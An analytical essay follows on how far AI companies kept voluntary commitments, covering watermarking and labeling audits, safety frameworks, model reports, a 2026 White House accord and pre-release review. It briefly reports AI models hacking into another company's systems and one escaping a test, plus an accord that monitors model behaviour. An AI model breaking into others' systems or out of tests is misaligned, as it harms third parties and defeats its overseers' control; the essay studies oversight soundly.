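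"Default" in the table means the company's flagship model made no sound or pictures, so the company got full marks. The eight companies whose models made either averaged about 84%. Stability AI lost a point for audio, and Apple lost all four points because it had said it intended to label AI images in their metadata but had not shown that it did.

Even 84% is well above the average for any other commitment:

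- Public reporting on what models can and can't do: 64%
- Research on risks to society: 55%
- Sharing information about risks: 53%
- Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws: 35%
- Work on society's greatest challenges: 35%
- Rewards for outsiders who report flaws: 34%
- Security of model weights: 17%

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting them. The average score was 17%, counting Palantir as a zero. The detailed results give Palantir full marks by default because it is not known to develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23%. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since a company that describes its defenses in detail can weaken them. But at least one AI developer met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

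An earlier review reached similar conclusions from different evidence. One year after the pledge, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies gave more evidence of watermarking and red-teaming than of information sharing or public reporting.

### Fifty image generators

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested products instead. Its sample was 50 widely used image generators, drawn from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and from popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

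The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, using its standard settings. One prompt was neutral ("A PhD student"), and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked for a fake picture of a flood in Maastricht.

The researchers searched each picture's metadata, checked for Content Credentials, and ran the two invisible-watermark detectors they could obtain. They also read each service's documentation and any public code. They counted a system as marking its output if they could detect a mark or the provider's documents described one. They counted a label only if it was in the saved picture, because a notice on the generator's website is not included when someone shares the file.

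| Kind of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services running their own model, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Services using another company's model, such as Bing and Canva | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Services that don't name the model they use | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The abstract describes the watermarking in 38% of the systems as "adequate", which is generous. Of these 19 systems, five marked only some of their pictures, and another six relied on ordinary metadata, which anyone can delete. The remaining eight, or 16% of all the systems studied, had signed metadata or an invisible watermark on all their pictures.

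The share of systems that added labels depends on how strictly one counts. The abstract of the 2025 version gives 8%, which matches the four systems that always added a label. *Missing the Mark*, the version Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig published in 2026, gives 18%, which matches the total when it includes five systems whose users could avoid the label, in some cases by paying. Only Adobe's Firefly always added both a mark and a label.

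The true share of marked systems may have been somewhat higher. The team could have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed and offered no detector for. Some services had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata.

Marks were often missing when a developer's model ran on other companies' services. Stability AI marked pictures in its own DreamStudio, but the researchers found no marks when they ran its models through Hugging Face's standard interface. Many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs also lacked the watermark that those developers used.

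Marking by the best-known generators has since improved. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and a different team found marks in 15 of 17 files from ten widely used tools. That test can't show whether the small apps, where marks were rarest in 2025, have caught up. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview from June, describes marking of commercial models' output as "limited but growing", and most common for images.

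### How Meta got full marks

Meta scored 100% for marking on the White House scorecard, but its own platform did badly when Indicator tested it. The four points in the scorecard help explain how both could happen.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the audio point for AudioSeal, its technique for watermarking AI-generated speech, and the image point for visible indicators on photorealistic pictures. Meta earned the point for detection tools by saying that it was building tools to find industry-standard markers at scale, and the last point by working on provenance standards with other members of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that includes technology companies.

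Publishing a watermarking technique doesn't show that every Meta product with an AI voice uses it. Tools still being built can't yet check anything, and a tool that finds other companies' markers on Instagram is different from one that tells people whether Meta's AI made a file. The rubric did not require a success rate for any of these techniques or tools.

In March 2026, Indicator found no sign of Content Credentials on output from meta.ai, and Instagram labeled few of the test images. Instagram's failure to label them did not break the White House pledge, which covered generators but not platforms, so the scorecard did not measure it. Six months later, Instagram did much better in the test by Rijsbosch's second team. Meta would have earned the same four points before and after, because the documents they were based on had not changed.

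### Whether the pledge changed what companies did

If the pledge caused companies to mark their output, signatories should have marked theirs more often than similar companies that never signed. The 50-generator study included five services that White House signatories ran themselves (ChatGPT, DreamStudio, Firefly, Gemini and Bing Image Creator), and all five marked their output. Only 14 of the other 45 systems did.

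But most of those 45 were small apps or models on Hugging Face, so the ten services running their own models make a fairer comparison. All four signatories in that group marked their pictures, as did four of the six non-signatories. If the two unmarked services had been picked at random from the ten, both would have been non-signatories a third of the time (6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3). The sample is too small to show that signing made a company more likely to mark its pictures.

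The signatories used stronger marks than the non-signatories. All four used signed metadata or an invisible watermark. Of the six non-signatories, only Runway did, while Ideogram, Midjourney and xAI used ordinary metadata. But companies already investing in strong marks may have been more willing to promise them. Adobe had already helped found C2PA when it signed, and Google was close to launching SynthID.

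Signing made even less difference to visible labels. Of the five signatories' services in the study, only Firefly put a label in the picture. Snapchat, whose owner did not sign the White House pledge, puts a small ghost icon on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking*.

Much of the work was under way before July 2023, though the pledge may have sped it up. C2PA was more than two years old and had published its specification. OpenAI had put colored squares on pictures from DALL·E 2. Google began its SynthID trial 39 days after the pledge, so its researchers must have started work well before the pledge.

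The dates of later releases give some idea of the law's influence. The table compares them with 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking duty and California's law took effect.

| Release | Date | Promised in 2023? | Time from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID trial for images | 29 August 2023 | Yes | Almost three years before |
| Content Credentials on DALL·E 3 images | Early 2024 | Yes | About two and a half years before |
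| Google's text watermark in Gemini | By October 2024 | No | Almost two years before |
| OpenAI's public checking tool, and SynthID on its images | 19 May 2026 | Yes, except public access to the tool | 75 days before |
| SynthID on supported OpenAI audio | 31 July 2026 | Yes | 2 days before |
| Anthropic's text watermark announced | 10 August 2026 | No | 8 days after |
| OpenAI's text watermark in the EU | 5 October 2026 | No | 64 days after |
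| Google's public SynthID site | 7 October 2026 | Yes, except public access | 66 days after |

The early image marks are hard to attribute to a deadline more than two years away. The pledge may have contributed, but OpenAI had another motive in 2024, a year of major elections. Quartz reported that David Robinson, then OpenAI's head of policy planning, told The Wall Street Journal that "election concern is absolutely driving a bunch of this work".

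Evidence for the law's influence is strongest for text. After holding back a text watermark for years, OpenAI released one in October 2026 "to comply with the EU AI Act" and turned it on automatically only for users in the EU.

For audio and public detectors, the evidence that the law prompted deployment is only circumstantial. OpenAI promised a detection tool in 2023 and opened one to the public in May 2026, less than three months before the legal deadline. The tool now checks images, audio and PDFs. OpenAI's announcement gave trust in online media as the reason for the tool and did not mention any law. The company may have released it then simply because it was ready.

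OpenAI pledged to mark AI-generated images but not text. It began attaching signed metadata to images within a year of the pledge and took more than three years to mark text. This is consistent with the pledge having mattered, but other differences could also explain the gap. Images were a bigger concern during elections, and C2PA offered a ready-made way to mark them. Text watermarks were easier to remove and more likely to drive away users.

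Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the pledge. The White House didn't record their practices and plans in July 2023, which would at least have given researchers a baseline. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they have done on each part of a commitment six months after making it, to clarify whether the promise changed their behavior. Even with such reports, the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 would make later changes hard to attribute, since every company could anticipate the deadline.

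### Why some parts were missing

The pledge's vague wording made it easy for companies to deliver little. It called for detection tools but didn't specify who should be able to use them. In May 2024, OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply to test a classifier for DALL·E 3 images. In the company's tests, it recognized about 98% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that AI had not made. OpenAI earned the scorecard's detection point for this tool, although the public couldn't use it. The company's point for marking audio was also based on a product with restricted access, Voice Engine, whose watermarked audio was available only in a limited preview.

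Loose wording also lets observers disagree about whether a company has kept a pledge. In July 2024, Transformer reported that OpenAI's program for rewarding people who find flaws excluded problems with its models, contrary to the pledge. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, saying it had expanded the program to include such problems.

But companies also failed to keep precise promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said which kind of metadata they would use to label AI content, yet neither showed a label on The Washington Post's Sora video, which had that metadata. Google, meanwhile, did more than its loosely worded promise required. It could have used removable metadata, but it built a watermark that survives most ordinary editing.

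Another explanation is that labeling burdens the company while mostly benefiting other people. Visible labels are cheap and easy to add, so Rijsbosch and colleagues think large companies avoid them because of their effect on users. Some smaller services charge customers to remove the label, which shows that people will pay to be without it.

Google added a watermark to Gemini's text in 2024 without any obligation, which goes against this reasoning. Companies can also benefit from marking content. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large developers want to keep AI-generated pictures off the social platforms that some of them own and out of their training data, since models trained on such pictures can get worse. Both benefits require a mark that software can read but not a visible label.

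Some companies labeled their AI content, but other companies did not support the labels. In a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI warned that the value of metadata to viewers "depends greatly" on whether their browser or platform has adopted the same specification, and that adoption was still limited. In the Sora test the following year, all eight platforms removed the credentials that OpenAI had attached.

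That can't excuse a company that controls both the generator and the platform. In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators on their own services.

Text watermarking has technical limits, especially for code. Nemecek and colleagues generated answers to programming problems with and without a SynthID text watermark, starting from the same random settings. In 25% to 31% of the pairs, the two answers were identical character for character, so no detector could tell them apart.

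Such limits don't explain why Meta's images lacked Content Credentials in March 2026. The technique was well established, and Meta had a seat on the committee that guides it. According to the 50-generator study a year earlier, Mistral, a much smaller French company, already attached Content Credentials to images from its assistant, Le Chat.

Finally, nobody with authority was checking whether companies kept their pledges. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC, quoted in Transformer, said companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" but had often not followed through. Outside tests may have helped, since four of the five platforms in Indicator's first audit had improved by the second. Instagram had not, though it faced the same public criticism and had the same five months to respond. The approaching laws could also explain some of the improvement on the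 other four.

Outside testers can't check some of the companies' claims. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could settle whether its text watermark harms quality by releasing matched answers generated with and without it, which would require little more than changing a setting. By September 2026, no company had done so for a deployed model. The companies' claims may still be true. Outsiders could directly check Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and their checks supported it.

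How far companies kept their pledges depended mostly on the burden to them and on whether they needed help from others. They were quickest to deliver marks that users wouldn't notice and that they could add on their own. Image marks met both conditions. Visible labels on generated pictures were unpopular with users, and labels on social media usually required cooperation between companies. Few of the shortfalls counted as broken promises, mainly because the pledges were vaguely worded, and the shortfalls could last so long because of the lack of checks.

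### Were the pledges worth having?

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March 2026 audit results confirmed that voluntary commitments by the companies it tested "cannot be taken seriously". He said consistent labeling takes coordination, which the platforms seemed "either unwilling or unable" to provide. Harris has a stake in the question because the act is one of the laws that replaced the promises, but the audit supports him on the platforms. They had made specific promises, most of them two years earlier, and even the best-performing platform failed to label a third of the AI content.

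The opposing view is that voluntary work produced the tools that laws later required. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg said in 2024 that the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments, as Transformer reported. The EU labeling code calls for much the same things as the pledge, including provenance data, watermarks and detectors. The European Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, according to Delbianco and colleagues, less than a month before the duties began. Requiring these methods would have been much harder if no company had shown they worked at scale. Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible, so each working product also made it harder for other companies to claim marking was impossible.

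This is a good argument for voluntary development but a weaker one for the pledge itself, because C2PA already existed, SynthID was nearly ready, and Google built its text watermark without having promised one. Most clearly, the pledge got competitors to accept publicly, before any of these laws applied, that marking and detecting AI content was their job. Harris's verdict is fair for the labels that people were supposed to see, but too harsh on the generators, since several companies marked their images years before they had to.

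## What the record predicts for other voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have volunteered for much more than labeling. Since 2023 they have also promised to write safety policies, report on new models, hire auditors and hold back models that are too dangerous. The labeling record suggests which of these promises they will keep on time:

- Companies publish a document or join a group sooner than they deliver a working result. Meta joined C2PA's steering committee 18 months before an audit found no sign of Content Credentials on its own generator's output.
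- Costly steps that no customer sees come late. On the White House scorecard, companies did worst on protecting model weights, which is expensive and makes no visible difference to users.
- Steps that need rivals to cooperate lag most. Generators marked images long before platforms reliably turned the marks into labels.
- Delivery speeds up as a legal deadline approaches. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio two days before the EU's marking duty began.

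Predictions drawn from the labeling record have to be tested against other commitments. The commitments on severe risks that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are a suitable test because they concern a different problem and their deadline has passed.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In a framework, a company explains which dangerous abilities it will test for, how much risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do if a model poses that much risk. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

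Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days. Several others waited until close to the deadline, with Meta publishing on 3 February 2025, Microsoft on 8 February and Amazon on 10 February. By then xAI also had a draft out. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks by March. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories.

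This fits the prediction that documents come early. But no law enforced the Paris date, so the prediction about deadlines was too narrow. A public event where ministers and journalists would notice a missing framework was apparently enough to make some very large companies hurry. Labeling had no such date, and companies released labeling features at scattered times over the next two years.

Reviewers thought much less of what the frameworks contained. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would lead them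 to pause development. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but no one can show that a company broke a commitment to pause if it never specified when it would do so.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is as capable as people.

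xAI's framework shows how little a missed date can cost. The company had said it would finish its draft within three months, by 10 May 2025. It published the finished version on 20 August. A date made the delay easy to see, but no one had the authority to do anything about it.

### Model reports, late and on time

In 2023 the White House signatories promised to publish reports on significant new models, describing their abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI accepted a similar duty in Seoul. Such a report usually appears as a "model card" or "system card". Five releases from 2025 show how much practice varied:

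| Model | Released | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | 7 August | None |

These cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the industry. They do count against a simple version of the first prediction, since a report is a document and two of these were weeks late. But before writing a report, a company has to do the harder work of running the tests and deciding what it is willing to disclose, while competitors are releasing their own models.

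Loose wording again gave companies room to delay or skip reports. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own system card. Both arguments depend on words that the 2023 pledge left undefined. The pledge would have settled both cases if it had listed the models it covered and required a report for each on the day anyone outside the company could use it.

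### Shelving a finished model

Few voluntary steps cost a company more than withholding a model it has already paid to train. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

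This is evidence against the prediction that costly, unseen steps come late. Customers would never have seen the test results, and OpenAI acted on them before release. But it acted after a very public failure, having confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

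The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company gives up much less by losing a few weeks of sales than by waiting a year while a rival takes the lead, and no company has yet publicly faced a decision about the longer delay.

Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI chose to tell them. If another company released a model despite a bad test result, it would look to outsiders like a company whose model had passed. Known cases of restraint therefore can't show how often companies hold back when they should.

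### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, a day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX). Zuckerberg wrote the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but their companies didn't sign.

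webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
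3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before. The 2023 pledges also called for outside scrutiny but didn't specify who would do the auditing (Fortune, 2023). Three years later, the accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no qualifications for one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring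 auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair, since an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters after the lunch that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a first set. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

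Nearly all of these are things a company can set up or write down, and the labeling and Seoul records suggest that companies will do them roughly on time. Five of the accord's six signatories were also original signatories in Seoul, and all five had published a framework by the Paris summit, although xAI's was a draft. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish an assessment and doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. By February 2027, all six companies could have met every deadline without outsiders learning any more about whether the controls work.

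Unlike the 2023 pledges, the new promise has a government body assigned to follow it up. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By negotiating the December dates, the task force has already made the accord easier to check.

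However, it has less legal pressure behind it than the EU had. Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so the companies face no upcoming federal law like the EU law that preceded OpenAI's text watermark in Europe. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report.

The promise to develop shared standards will probably take the longest to fulfill. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Competitors would have to agree on its rules, and two of the largest AI companies haven't signed the accord it would serve.

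### A review process that nobody outside can read

The federal government has a separate voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework defining which models qualify. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was "complete by the deadline". But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls the text that companies were in Washington to review on 4 August the current draft, and it wasn't clear whether that text was final.

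The White House doesn't plan to publish it, so outsiders can't even confirm that a finished document exists. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the exact tests for hacking skill secret is defensible, because publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass them. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which models qualify or how much time the government gets.

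The timing may be a weakness. As Forlini quotes the order, companies have "up to 30 days" to submit a model before its release. If there is no minimum, a company could submit a model the day before launch and still comply.

Companies will probably take part anyway. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. Each company can submit a model without waiting for a competitor. Each also has reason to fear refusing, because the government has just shown that it can stop a release by other means. In June, it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had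 strengthened their security.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If companies accepted the proposal, it would be their most expensive commitment so far and the one that depends most on rivals doing the same.

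The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a test passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreed limit would set the lowest perplexity a model could have without new safeguards.

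A number is a big advantage over the wording of 2023, if everyone measures it the same way. The companies would have to agree on the test passages, keep them out of training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered within four days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. That can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

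The exchange has so far followed the labeling pattern, with figures and offers to cooperate arriving within days. Agreement on a limit that delays a product will take much longer and may never come.

### What delivery would look like

The table restates these expectations as forecasts that can be proven wrong. If a promise has no deadline, the table gives a reasonable one.

| Promise | What outsiders would see | By when | Forecast |
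|---|---|---|---|
| External auditors under the accord | Each of the six companies names its auditor and the models it will examine | 31 December 2026, set by the accord | At least five name an auditor by mid-January; fewer name the models |
| Roadmaps for safety controls | Six published roadmaps with dated steps | 31 December 2026, set by the accord | Most appear on time, with few measurable targets |
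| Controls that work | Auditors' findings, including failures and repairs | 30 June 2027 | No more than two companies publish them |
| Shared safety standards | One published text that all six companies accept | 31 December 2027 | Arrives after each company's own standards, or not at all |
| Federal review before release | A statement, for every major model, of when the government received it | Each release from January 2027 | Companies submit most models, but outsiders can confirm only some |
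| Limits on capability | A signed text with a number, a method and an outside tester | 31 December 2027 | Companies compare measurements, but no agreed limit delays a model |

If most of the six companies published candid audit findings by June, the labeling record would have been a poor guide to promises about severe risks. A failure to name auditors by January would also count against the record, because naming one is easy and the companies would have done less than the record suggests.

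### Why severe risks may be different

Labeling is only one case, and it is unusual because a label on Instagram may depend on several companies. An AI company can test its own model for dangerous abilities without help from competitors, so most of the delays in labeling may have no counterpart in safety testing.

The White House scorecard gives only limited support to that argument. Companies can largely do red-teaming and protect model weights alone, yet they scored far lower on these than on marking. Even allowing for work that companies kept secret, this suggests that being able to act alone isn't enough to make companies follow through when a step is expensive and users don't notice it.

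A stronger reason to expect a different outcome is that a company has more to lose from its own accidents than from an unlabeled fake. A deepfake that has lost its marks mostly harms the person in it and the people it deceives, but a company can be sued when its model breaks into other firms' computers. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Executives and researchers also live in the world their models affect, and many have described the danger in personal terms.

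Competition works against this motive. A company that delays a model bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that "race dynamics" were driving unsafe decisions whose costs fell on the American people, and called for legal liability and regulation. The largest disasters would also cost far more than any company could pay, so fear of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent them.

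### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries let us compare these motives. The US chemical industry's main trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In the program's early years, no outside party checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't punish those that fell short.

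King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies. Members didn't improve faster than nonmembers and, if anything, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

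Such comparisons are difficult because companies that join a program may differ from those that don't. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to allow for this and found a worse result, with toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same economists, estimated that the program had reduced accidents by about 69%.

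The contrast supports the objection about severe risks. Pollution mostly harms a plant's neighbors, but an explosion also kills workers, destroys the plant and brings lawsuits. Under the same voluntary program, the same companies seem to have made progress where they themselves stood to lose a lot. Unlabeled AI content is more like the pollution, and a model that hacks its way out of a test is more like the explosion. The comparison is weaker for catastrophes, because chemical companies had enough accidents to learn from, while an AI company might get no warning before its worst one.

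American nuclear power is the more encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how its inspectors graded each plant and how the grades became known among the utilities' chief executives, who knew that one more accident could ruin them all. Poor grades could also make insurance more expensive, and a federal regulator was ready to act if pressure from within the industry failed. The institute kept its grades from the public. Self-regulation can therefore improve safety without public disclosure, provided that the people who see the results can penalize poor performance.

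The AI accord has outside assessors and a government task force but no shared inspector. Its companies don't have to show their results to competitors or insurers.

### Features that make a commitment checkable

For outsiders to tell whether a company kept a promise, they need to know what they are looking for, when to look and where. The labeling, Seoul and chemical records point to six features:

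- The promise names the products or models it covers, so a company can't decide after a release that a model wasn't "significant".
- It has a date. Even without a law behind it, the Paris summit hurried companies that had been slow.
- It describes a result that someone can measure, with a minimum level. "Robust" meant nothing in particular in 2023, and the EU labeling code still has no minimum success rate.
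- The company reports what it already does when it signs, which later shows whether the promise changed anything.
- People whom the company didn't choose can get the evidence. Indicator could test platform labels by uploading files, but nobody outside can test a model that a company hasn't released.
- It specifies who will check and what happens after a miss.

A company could satisfy the first five and still fail, much as TikTok and LinkedIn broke precise promises when they left The Washington Post's Sora video unlabeled. Those five features make failure visible, but only the last ensures that it has consequences, and none of the new American promises includes that feature in writing.

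Precision also makes agreement harder, and Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign even the accord's general text. A measurable target can encourage a company to do well on the measure and neglect everything else, which was one of Kaplan's objections to perplexity. Some evidence also has to stay private. A company shouldn't publish how it protects its model weights, but it can let an auditor examine those protections and publish the auditor's conclusion.

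The accord's clause on auditors could meet most of these tests with a few additions. Each signatory might promise that by 30 June 2027 an auditor approved by the task force will have examined every model the company offers to the public, and will publish which controls it tested, which failed and when the company repaired them. If a company missed the date, the task force would announce it. A journalist could then check in an afternoon whether the company had kept its promise.
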